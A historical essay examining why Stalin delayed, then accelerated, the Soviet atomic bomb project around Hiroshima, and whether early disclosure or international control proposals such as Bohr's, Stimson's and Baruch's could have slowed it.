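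On 3 December 1944 the State Defense Committee, the small wartime body through which Stalin ran the country, gave the project a more powerful patron by moving it from Molotov to Beria. A later Soviet minister for the nuclear industry called this the turning point, and Holloway agrees that the work sped up. Even so, the plans that Beria and Kurchatov sent Stalin in May 1945 called for a larger laboratory but not for an industry to go with it.

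The Soviets showed one sign of greater ambition that month, when Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany to look for what was left of the Uranium Project. They found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. The oxide contained roughly 85 tonnes of uranium, more than the first Soviet reactor would need, and Kurchatov later said it had saved him a year. Soviet intelligence also knew that the Americans had taken some 1,000 tonnes of ore from the future Soviet zone and had bombed the uranium works at Oranienburg. This was strong evidence that the Americans took uranium seriously, and it did not depend on trusting any spy.

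### Why good intelligence was not enough

Stalin waited partly because Beria did not believe his own spies. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who wrote that Beria had suspected disinformation from the beginning and thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort on work which had no future". According to Holloway, Beria found the Cambridge spies' reports too good to be true.

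The officer's testimony is open to doubt because veterans of Soviet intelligence had every reason to blame the neglect of their work on Beria, whose colleagues had him shot in 1953. Kovalchuk and colleagues say instead that Beria treated the reports "with the utmost care", but he may also have been careful because he suspected a trap. His actions fit that suspicion fairly well. He passed the reports to Kurchatov and kept the spies working, which took few resources, but he did not ask for factories.

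Groves and Beria both prepared for the worst, with opposite results. Groves feared a German bomb, so he treated his lack of information as a reason to build faster. Beria feared a hoax, and even excellent information could not rule one out, because a good hoax would have looked the same. Kurchatov could judge whether the physics in the reports was sound, but secrecy kept him from showing them to most of his colleagues, so Beria had few independent opinions to rely on.

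The war was the other obvious reason to wait. It killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and devastated the western part of the country. Kapitsa's argument was strong while the war lasted, and a Soviet Manhattan Project in 1943 would have taken steel and engineers from the army when it could least spare them.

But the war cannot fully explain the delay, because Stalin did not start a crash programme when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Soviet Union still had to move half a million troops to the Far East to fight Japan, but it could have spared more than 400 people for the bomb project. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway concluded that Stalin, Beria and Molotov did not yet understand how much the bomb would soon matter in international relations.

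### What happened at Potsdam?

On the evening of 24 July, eight days after the test in New Mexico, Truman walked over to Stalin at the Potsdam conference and told him the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He left his own interpreter behind to make the conversation look casual. Molotov recalled that Truman never called it an atomic bomb, "but we got the point at once".

Nobody wrote down the conversation at the time, and accounts of Stalin's answer differ. The U.S. State Department's *Editor’s Note* prints those of Byrnes and Leahy, both based on what Truman told them. In Byrnes's version, Stalin said he was glad to hear of the bomb and hoped the Americans would use it, while Leahy heard that Stalin had shown no special interest. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, was standing nearby and thought Stalin had only said "thank you". Stalin's interpreter said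 Stalin just nodded.

Stalin's remarks afterwards matter more for the Soviet project. In *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, Gordin cites the memoirs of the Soviet commander Marshal Georgii Zhukov, who wrote that Stalin told Molotov that evening that they must talk to Kurchatov about "the acceleration of our work". The Nuclear Museum quotes another version, in which Stalin complained that the Americans "simply want to raise the price". Gordin concludes that Truman seems to have accelerated the Soviet bomb.

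Another account, though a weak one, comes from a Russian historian who was at Potsdam as a very junior official. He told the reviewer for The New York Review of Books that he had overheard Stalin sending a message to speed up the project as much as possible. The reviewer gave this little weight because the historian's own book contained many serious errors.

Holloway accepts that Zhukov, Molotov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko all recorded some remark about speeding up work on the bomb. But he pointed out to the Nuclear Museum that Stalin did not change his plans for attacking Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised Stalin territory and privileges in the Far East for joining the war against Japan, and he was afraid the war would end before he joined. If he had left Potsdam expecting an atomic bomb to finish Japan within weeks, he would have had a strong reason to attack sooner. He did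 not bring the attack forward until after Hiroshima, when he moved it up by forty-eight hours.

Stalin may well have told Kurchatov to hurry, but he could have done that without committing any factories to the project. The August decree suggests that nobody had spent July preparing a crash programme. It ordered the new committee to draw up a plan of work and gave it ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the project should take over.

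### The decree of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a State Defense Committee decree creating a nine-member Special Committee, chaired by Beria. Its members included Georgii Malenkov, one of the most senior men in the Communist Party; Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the state planning agency; and Boris Vannikov, the minister for munitions. Only two members, Kurchatov and Kapitsa, were scientists. Kurchatov had spent 1944 asking for materials from ministries that had other priorities, and he now sat on a committee with people who could give those ministries orders.

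The second clause put the committee in charge of everything from geological surveys to the production of a bomb. The clause included uranium deposits "in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, and other countries", which shows how little confidence Stalin's government had in its own supplies. The third clause set up a Technical Council, with eight academics among its eleven members, to examine scientific proposals before the committee decided on them. The fourth created the First Main Directorate, an agency to supervise the laboratories and run the plants.

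Clauses 5 and 6 required the committee to submit a plan to Stalin, but let it issue orders to other departments without waiting. When it needed a government decision, it could go directly to him. It also got its own staff and an account at the State Bank.

Under clause 7, the committee itself would decide how much money, labour and material the First Main Directorate needed, and the planning agency would enter the figures in the budget as "Special Expenditures". The decree set no ceiling. Officials in ordinary Soviet ministries had to bargain with the planners for supplies, but the planners had to find whatever the committee asked for. Clause 8 created a special department in the planning agency to do this, headed by a deputy chairman who was relieved of all other work. Clause 9 exempted the Directorate and its institutes and factories from registering their staff with the financial authorities.

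Clause 10 removed Vannikov from the munitions ministry to run the First Main Directorate. Clause 11 forbade any organisation or person to interfere in the Directorate's work, or ask about it, without special permission. Clause 12 set the ten-day deadline for transferring institutes and factories.

The last clause put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, including the work of the army's spies. The stated aim was to get "more complete technical and economic information". Espionage, which had been a substitute for a large project, now became one source of information for it.

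The committee's members clashed despite its money and rank. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but couldn't read the score, because he knew no physics. He asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. By mid-1946 Kapitsa was off the project.

### "On a Russian scale"

On 25 January 1946 Stalin met Kurchatov in the Kremlin for an hour, with Molotov and Beria present. In *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946), Kurchatov recorded Stalin as saying that small-scale work was not worth the time and effort. Stalin told him that they should work broadly, "on a Russian scale", that they would get every possible help, and that they need not look for the cheapest paths. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin also told him to ask for whatever he liked, because "You won't be refused."

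In the published English translation of the notes, Stalin next said that it was not necessary to carry out the work "quickly and in vulgar fundamental forms". Taken literally, this conflicts with the June 1946 plan for the bomb, which set a deadline less than two years away, and with the request at the end of the notes for a list of measures to speed up the work. Stalin may have meant that Kurchatov should not do a quick and crude job to save money, which would fit the remark about cheap paths just before it. The translation may also be clumsy, and the published extract has gaps. This single phrase is weak evidence that Stalin was in no hurry.

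The rest of the conversation was about people. Stalin thought Soviet scientists were too modest and lived badly, and said the state could afford to let several thousand of them live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. He wanted to use German scientists, equipment and factories as much as possible. There were also misgivings about whether Ioffe, Kapitsa and two other leading physicists were working for the good of the Motherland, so even with unlimited money, the scientists had to worry about whether Stalin and Beria trusted them.

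### Building RDS-1

The most urgent shortage was uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. It had some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and access to an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which would not produce much. In December Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. In 1946, however, prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the southern edge of the Soviet zone of Germany. Most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe.

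The project had a thousand people in early 1945. By 1951 it had grown far larger, according to official figures that Holloway cited to the Nuclear Museum.

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | about 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | over 100,000 |
| Construction | over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium works | about 100,000 |

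The Soviet total for a single year was over 600,000 people, somewhat more than the Manhattan Project employed over its whole life. Prisoners dug uranium in Central Asia and put up the building for the first plutonium reactor. The New York Review of Books quotes Holloway's finding that very few of the prisoners in the mines went free, even after they had served their sentences. Holloway notes in his 2004 review that the pressure for quick results led managers to neglect their workers' health and safety and also harmed the environment.

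Kurchatov chose graphite as the moderator for his reactors because studies suggested that a graphite reactor could produce plutonium on an industrial scale a year sooner than a heavy-water reactor. Kovalchuk and colleagues describe how Kurchatov's team tested uranium blocks in a large army tent in 1946, then built and dismantled four trial piles. The fifth, F-1, contained about 450 tonnes of graphite and nearly 50 tonnes of uranium. It sustained a chain reaction on the evening of 25 December 1946. When Beria came to see it, he asked "Is that it?" and how he could be sure it was working.

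The Soviets built the production reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, and it reached full power in June 1948. A chemical plant to extract the plutonium opened that December, followed in February 1949 by a metal works to turn it into bomb parts. By the middle of 1949 there was enough plutonium for one bomb. The Kurchatov Institute's history describes construction at record pace and mentions no breakdown, but Holloway says that problems closed the reactor for a year. A closure that long is hard to fit between June 1948 and the summer of 1949, so he probably exaggerated its length.

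While the plants were going up, the government set up KB-11, a secret laboratory at Sarov, east of Moscow, to design the bomb. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) called the bombs "jet engines" and ordered two kinds: RDS-1, a counterpart to the American plutonium bomb, and RDS-2, a counterpart to the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The police ministry was to build the laboratory without an approved plan or cost estimate, and the state would pay the actual cost. Although the country was short of almost everything, the resolution promised the scientists three meals a day and set aside 1,000 metres of silk cloth for the site.

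Khariton, who ran KB-11, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. It probably wasn't an exact copy, and Khariton's group had to check everything in Fuchs's description in case he was wrong or the Americans had misled him. Kurchatov could tell only a few colleagues where the ideas came from. Some of the others believed a second Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition.

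Days after Nagasaki, the Americans published some of what Stalin needed in the Smyth Report. It described which methods of making bomb material had worked, though not how to build a bomb. Groves thought people could guess the broad outline from the newspapers anyway. Critics at the time objected that the outline was the valuable part, because anyone who started with the right approach would work out the details.

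The Soviet Union quickly published a Russian translation, under the imprint of the state railway publishing house, and its text shows how closely somebody had read the original. Wellerstein recounts how the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the editions in 1948. The first American printing included a sentence saying that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which fission products build up in a reactor and absorb neutrons, had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The Americans cut that sentence from the second edition, which came out in September 1945. The Russian translation mainly followed the second edition but included the missing sentence word for word. The translators must have had both versions and noticed the cut, and they would have realized that the Americans thought the sentence worth hiding.

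Despite all this help, the project ran late. The 1946 resolution called for a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948, but the bomb, RDS-1, wasn't tested until 29 August 1949, twenty months behind Kurchatov's schedule. That was still early enough to alarm Americans. Enrichment was even further behind. The uranium bomb was supposed to be ready for testing by June 1948, but the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

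The Americans took about 31 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first bomb test. The Soviet project took about 32, even though it had a description of the finished bomb from the start. Copying the design saved effort at KB-11, but a bomb needs plutonium, and espionage could not supply the reactors and chemical works that make it. The comparison somewhat understates the value of the spies, because the Soviet Union matched the American pace despite being much poorer than the United States and having just lost much of its industry.

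Russians have argued bitterly about who deserves the credit for the Soviet bomb. In 1992 a Russian journal published documents from the foreign intelligence archives as *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project*. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the dispute involved more than the pride of two institutions, because people were asking whether Russian science had made a real contribution or whether the country could keep up with the West only by stealing from it. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that espionage saved about a year. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates are that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage in 1951 or 1952, which would make the saving two or three years. Nobody can measure the saving directly, but Kovalchuk and colleagues have a reason to prefer the lower number because the scientists founded their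 institute. Both estimates cover only how fast a crash programme would have gone, not whether Stalin would have ordered one.

### What did Hiroshima add?

The bombing of Hiroshima proved to Stalin that the bomb worked, showed how powerful it was, and gave him evidence that the Americans would use it and reason to think that Soviet gains from the war were at risk. The spies' reports had not fully established any of these points. Holloway's work supports some of them more than others.

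The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August proved that an atomic bomb worked, so Beria could no longer suspect that the whole enterprise was disinformation. This proof also made the Soviet gamble much safer than the American one had been. Roosevelt's government had paid for its plants before anyone knew whether a bomb would work, but by the time Stalin made the bomb a priority, the Americans had exploded three, including the test.

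But the first of those explosions was on 16 July. Stalin had probably seen reports about the coming test before he reached Potsdam, and when Truman mentioned a new weapon on 24 July, Stalin had good reason to guess that the test had succeeded. Holloway says there is no good evidence of exactly when Stalin knew. If he understood then, he had his proof almost two weeks before Hiroshima, and the only response that witnesses remember is a remark about speeding up Kurchatov's work.

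Stalin already knew about the bomb, but the scale of the destruction was new to him. The intelligence reports had predicted an explosion equivalent to about 5,000 tonnes of TNT. When the Soviet Union tested its own copy in 1949, the yield was about 20,000 tonnes. Holloway says the Hiroshima bomb was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected, and that its impact on a city was part of the background to the August decree. This is plausible, and it helps explain why the men who had read the reports calmly in June reacted so differently in August.

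It is less clear whether Stalin knew that the Americans meant to use the bomb. Carnegie Quarterly says that Fuchs had reported a plan to use it against Japan if the test succeeded. In 2018, after many more documents had become public, Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he had seen none showing that Stalin knew of the plan, and called Hiroshima "a shock and a surprise". Byrnes's memoirs say that Truman told Stalin of the plan at Potsdam, but Byrnes did not hear the conversation. Even if Stalin had been told, he had some reason to doubt that the Americans would use the bomb so soon, and he evidently did not base his own war plans on it.

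American readiness to use the bomb could have made Stalin fear either blackmail or an actual nuclear attack. The Kurchatov Institute's history says it was obvious to Soviet leaders that their country would most likely be the next target. Shamberg, an economist who had spent most of his career in the Soviet Union, likewise writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) that Stalin felt exposed to blackmail and even to a nuclear strike. Holloway agrees that Stalin feared blackmail, but not that he feared a strike. He finds that Stalin expected the next war in twenty or thirty years, perhaps after Germany and Japan had recovered. Stalin went on demobilising his army and converting arms factories to civilian work through 1946 and 1947. Even with his country exhausted, he would have been unlikely to do that if he had expected an atomic attack on his cities.

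The institute's version also serves its own interests, because it calls the Soviet bomb a "nuclear shield", and a shield looks more necessary if an attack was coming. The same history says that the Americans timed their first test to put pressure on Stalin at Potsdam. The records show that Truman had instead delayed the conference to fit the test, which still reflects badly on the American side.

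Soviet gains were first at risk in the Far East. Stalin wanted the southern half of Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and rights over railways and ports in Manchuria, and he could lose them if Japan surrendered before he attacked. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway explains that Soviet leaders thought Japan was about to lose anyway, so they saw the bombing as unnecessary and as a cunning move against them. Fear of losing these gains explains why Stalin hurried his attack on Japan, but not why he issued the decree of 20 August, because by then Soviet troops were already in Manchuria and the Japanese emperor had announced the surrender.

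The wider fear fits the decree much better. According to Holloway, Stalin thought the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the peace settlement, above all in Europe, without having to fight for it. For this to work, other governments had to know that the bomb existed, that it could destroy a city, and that the United States was willing to use it, as they all did after Hiroshima. In June 1945, when the American bomb was still secret, Stalin could treat it as a technical matter and leave it to Kurchatov. He could no longer do so once the bomb was public and the Americans could bargain with it.

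Holloway argues that the danger, for Stalin, was "the American monopoly of the bomb" more than the bomb itself. This explains the long delay and the sudden rush better than any intelligence failure does. But Stalin left no account of his reasons, so the argument rests partly on memoirs and on what he did afterwards. It also leaves open whether he would have ordered the same effort a little later if the Americans had kept their bomb secret.

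Stalin also tried to deny the Americans any advantage from their monopoly by acting unimpressed. He criticised Molotov for being too soft with the Americans and British. Although his government had ordered two kinds of atomic bomb in June 1946, he told the journalist Alexander Werth later that year that such bombs were meant to frighten "people with weak nerves".

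## Could the Soviet acceleration have been avoided?

More than a year before Stalin ordered a crash programme, Niels Bohr warned Roosevelt and Churchill that a secret American bomb would lead to an arms race. Over the next two years other scientists and officials repeated the warning and proposed telling Stalin about the bomb, showing it to Japan without attacking a city, and putting atomic energy under international control. None of these things happened, so whether they would have slowed Stalin down is partly guesswork, though some guesses have much better evidence than others.

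### Bohr's case for telling Moscow early

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the Manhattan Project when he reached England. Oppenheimer later said, in lectures published by The New York Review of Books, that Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood. Bohr also expected that other countries would find the huge plants of 1943 much easier to build in 1953 or 1963. In *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he quotes the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944, in which he warned that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security" unless governments agreed on how to control the new materials.

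Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or somebody speaking for him, to talk to Stalin while the two countries were still allies and before there was a bomb. The two governments would tell the world only after they had agreed on control. Bohr wrote in March 1945 that if the Americans waited too long, their approach might look like coercion, in which "no great nation can be expected to acquiesce".

Control would also require extraordinary openness. Every country would have full access to scientific discoveries, and every major industrial or military plant would be open to international control. Bohr knew that such openness suited Stalin's Soviet Union badly, but he hoped that an early offer of partnership, including help with science and industry, would change Soviet policy.

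Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and an old friend of Roosevelt's, took the idea to the president early in 1944 and came away thinking that Roosevelt agreed. Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May went badly. Churchill bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. Roosevelt gave Bohr a long and friendly hearing on 26 August. But less than a month later, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), which also mentioned using the bomb on Japan, rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted to inform Stalin privately, not the world.

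Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because Roosevelt took no steps towards Bohr's plan. Bernstein concludes that Roosevelt was practising his usual "genial deception" on his visitors. Frankfurter remembered him saying that the bomb "worried him to death", but Bush noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that the president had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about.

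Roosevelt had reasons to keep quiet. He might want to trade the secret for Soviet concessions later. Under the Quebec Agreement, neither the United States nor Britain could pass information to anyone else without the other's consent, so Churchill could block an approach to Stalin. Bernstein suggests that Roosevelt may also have wanted to keep the project officially secret because the Soviets could not then ask about it without admitting that they were spying on it.

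Bush and Conant made a more modest proposal to Stimson in September 1944. They told him that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these plans written partly with AI in mind. They suggested sharing the science, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and setting up international inspections. Their estimate was almost exactly right if counted from Hiroshima, since the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

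### Warnings from Chicago

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the chairman, Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a report on the political consequences of the bomb. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they argued that if the main goal was an agreement to prevent nuclear war, a surprise attack on Japan might destroy any chance of reaching it. They warned that such an attack would mean "a flying start toward an unlimited armaments race" (quoted in a Stanford University chronology). They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to Japan before using it on civilians. According to Vaynman (2005), they also called for a long-range national policy aimed primarily at international control.

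A demonstration would still have proved to Stalin that the bomb worked. Franck's committee argued that the United States would win other countries' trust more easily if it had not begun by destroying a city without warning. A demonstration with no negotiations afterwards would have done little to prevent a race.

Some members of the Interim Committee had already discussed a demonstration over lunch on 31 May. They rejected it because the bomb might fail and stiffen Japanese resistance, or Japan might move prisoners of war into the target area. Franck took his report to Washington on 12 June. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the committee met again on 21 June and reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb.

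The Interim Committee did accept part of Bohr's argument. Its scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer and Fermi, had recommended informing Russia, France and China before using the weapon, and inviting their suggestions about cooperation. In the same letter, reproduced in Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), the panel also accepted an obligation to use the weapons to save American lives. The committee agreed that Truman should raise the subject with Stalin at Potsdam. But Byrnes and Churchill opposed this, and Truman made only his vague remark about a new weapon. Oppenheimer wrote that the remark was meant to spare the Americans "the worst reproaches for double-dealing".

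On 17 July, the day after the test in New Mexico, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been given detailed surrender terms and had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. The appeal was mainly moral, but it also addressed America's responsibility after the war for bringing the new "forces of destruction under control". Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*.

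### Stimson changes his mind

At Potsdam, Stimson still hoped to use the bomb to change the Soviet Union. In a private paper for Truman, he suggested exploring how the American "head-start" and the Soviet wish to take part could help remove the basic difficulties between the two countries, by which he meant above all the Soviet police state. He had given up this hope by September, when Stimson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the Soviets would resent a demand for reform so much that it would make reform less likely.

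Stimson now argued that if the United States and Britain kept the bomb to themselves, the Soviet Union would almost certainly begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". If the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder to build their own. He thought it much less important whether they needed four years or twenty than whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded. He admitted that his approach might help them get a bomb a little sooner, but thought the risk worth taking.

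Stimson proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly, after talking to the British. It would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock away the bombs it had if all three agreed never to use one without the consent of the others. France, China and the United Nations could join later. He believed the Soviets would not take a proposal from a large conference of nations seriously.

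Truman asked his cabinet for written views after a meeting on 21 September. Patterson agreed entirely with Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. But Truman never made the direct offer. The United States, Britain and Canada announced that they would seek international control, and in December Byrnes went to Moscow to propose a United Nations commission, which Stalin accepted. In his interview with the Nuclear Museum, Holloway says that the American and Soviet governments did not discuss the substance of the problem between Hiroshima and June 1946.

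Few officials in Washington shared Stimson's urgency. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a widespread belief that the monopoly would last for years and be useful in the meantime. American forces were shrinking, and the bomb seemed the best protection for Europe. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One war plan assumed that the United States would most probably remain the only atomic power until 1956. Officials who expected the monopoly to last that long had little reason to concede much for an agreement in 1945.

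Stimson wrote his memorandum on 11 September, three weeks after Stalin set up the Special Committee. He told Truman there was evidence that the Soviet effort might already have begun.

### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department, to work out an American position. A panel of consultants did the detailed work, led by David Lilienthal, the former head of a federal power agency, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist. They decided that inspectors alone could never keep nations from secretly turning reactors and enrichment plants to military use. They therefore proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Nations could keep power stations that ran on "denatured" material, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use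 in a bomb.

The plan also prepared for the agreement's collapse by spreading the Authority's plants across several countries, so that no nation could seize them all and leave its rivals helpless. Oppenheimer and his colleagues said nothing about punishment. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that their plan depended on transparency and on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

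Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the plan. Andrei Gromyko responded with a Soviet plan five days after Baruch's presentation.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal (March 1946) | Baruch (14 June 1946) | Gromyko (19 June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants; private industry keeps mining and refining | No international ownership |
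| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Eliminated once no other state can build one | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Not covered | Swift and certain punishment | Each country applies its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not covered | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The two sides argued most about the veto, which let any of the five great powers block action by the Security Council. Several Americans pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because the only real punishment for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other countries could go to war without the council's permission. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly back down.

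The order of the steps was a much harder problem. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have revealed enough to reassure Washington without making Stalin fear for the survival of his state.

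By the middle of 1946, on their account, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Whether, or only when?

There is little doubt that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb eventually. It had good physicists, and in the end it found enough uranium. The harder question is when, and it helps to split the date into two parts:

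$$\text{date of first bomb} = \text{start of crash programme} + \text{time taken}$$

The Soviet acceleration began in August 1945, and the bomb took four years. Hiroshima could affect only the start date, while espionage mainly affected how long the work took. Estimates of the time espionage saved range from the Kurchatov Institute's one year to the two or three implied by Carnegie Quarterly, and they are informed judgements rather than measurements. Kurchatov credited the captured German uranium with saving a year, but this may overlap with the time saved by espionage, so the two can't simply be added.

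It is harder to estimate how much time the crash programme saved. Britain and France offer a very rough comparison. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, restarted its project after the war and tested a bomb in October 1952. France tested one in February 1960. A Soviet project with ordinary priority might therefore have finished three to ten years later than it did, but Britain and France differed from the Soviet Union in so many ways that this range is little better than a guess.

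There is no single figure for Hiroshima, because the answer depends on what would have happened instead.

### If there had been no bomb by 1945

Without the fear of Germany, the United States would probably have finished its bomb later, in peacetime. Soviet physicists had studied chain reactions before the Manhattan Project existed and would still have been interested. Holloway thinks they could have continued without stolen secrets, though more slowly. Stalin would also have had a use for their work. After 1945 he spent heavily on rockets, radar and jet engines to prepare for the distant war he expected. He is unlikely to have ignored atomic weapons for long, especially with spies reporting on an American project still under way.

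But the evidence that the Soviet effort would have been slower is stronger here than in any other case. Three months before Hiroshima, with the war in Europe over, Beria and Kurchatov were still asking only for a larger laboratory. Without a working American bomb, Beria could have gone on suspecting a hoax, and postwar rebuilding would have competed with the bomb project for steel and workers.

Suppose the Americans had first tested a bomb in 1948 and Stalin had then ordered a four-year crash programme. He would have had a bomb in 1952, three years later than he did. The delay might have been shorter, since Kurchatov's laboratory would have used the extra years to build an experimental reactor and train people. It seems plausible that the Soviet Union would have built its bomb one to three years later, but not that it would never have built one.

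### If the United States had built the bomb but not used it

Japan might have surrendered in July 1945, after the test but before Hiroshima. The Americans could then have kept the bomb secret for a while. Stalin's limited response to Truman's hint at Potsdam suggests that a secret bomb, even one he knew about, worried him much less than a public one.

The secret would not have lasted, though. Truman's government would have had to explain to Congress where nearly $2 billion had gone. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Groves supported publishing the Smyth Report partly to justify the project's cost, and he would have needed a justification even more if the bomb had played no part in winning the war. The Soviet programme might have started some months, or perhaps a year, later.

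The public demonstration that Franck's committee wanted would have gained less time, because it would have shown every government in Europe the American monopoly that Stalin feared. Carnegie Quarterly quotes Holloway's view that even if Truman's officials had given up all thought of using the bomb for diplomatic pressure, Stalin and Molotov would still have seen it as "a factor in the balance of power".

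The history of the hydrogen bomb supports him. In the summer of 1949 Soviet scientists recommended going ahead with one, and Beria did nothing for months. Then Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, and within about four weeks Stalin had signed the decrees for a Soviet one. Nobody had yet tested such a weapon or used one on a city. The comparison isn't perfect, because by 1950 Stalin had already seen what the Americans could do with an atomic bomb and was much more suspicious of them.

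Without Hiroshima, he would have had no ruined city as evidence of what the bomb could do, and less reason to think that the Americans would use it. He might have spent a little less or waited a little longer, but he probably would not have left the work to a small laboratory.

### If Truman had told Stalin properly

Bohr saw the bomb as a common threat, and so a basis for cooperation. Holloway agreed with him when he began his book on Stalin and the bomb, but had changed his mind by the end. He told the Nuclear Museum that it was very hard to imagine Stalin sharing Bohr's view. Truman did not share it either. Holloway is sure that Stalin "would have wanted his own bomb" whatever anyone told him.

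Holloway still thinks Truman should have followed the Interim Committee's advice. Truman could have said at Potsdam that both countries were working on the bomb, that the Americans meant to use theirs on Japan, and that the two governments would have to discuss how to handle it after the war. Holloway believes this might have made relations between the two countries less hostile. But he also recognizes that Stalin might have asked for details Truman would not give him, which would have made the announcement sound like a threat.

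Candour with Stalin could even have brought the Soviet bomb forward, because an official statement from Roosevelt in 1944 would have done much to settle Beria's doubts about his spies. Bohr would have answered that the purpose of an early approach was to start negotiating before either side had a lead to protect. That is a fair answer, but the approach would have worked only if Stalin had accepted foreign inspectors in 1944, and nothing in his later behaviour suggests that he would have. Candour would probably have improved the tone of what followed without changing the date of RDS-1 by much.

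### If the United States had made a serious offer of shared control

The best argument that the Americans missed a chance is that nobody made Stalin the offer Stimson had in mind. Baruch's plan was a poor test of Soviet intentions, since even a much less suspicious government might have rejected it. The Soviet Union, exhausted by the war, also had good reason to want to avoid the expense of a crash programme.

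The Soviets even showed some signs of flexibility. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway says that Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained in October 1946 that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. A few weeks later Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved.

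Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin wanted a deal. The change made the Soviet position look more reasonable while Stalin's government was already building the bomb as fast as it could. Molotov's control system would also have operated within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Skobeltsyn himself expected any international authority to be American in practice. According to the review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the Baruch Plan would have been unacceptable to Stalin even if it had preserved the veto. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He was speaking with hindsight and had an interest in making the outcome seem inevitable, but he had also represented the Soviet Union in the negotiations.

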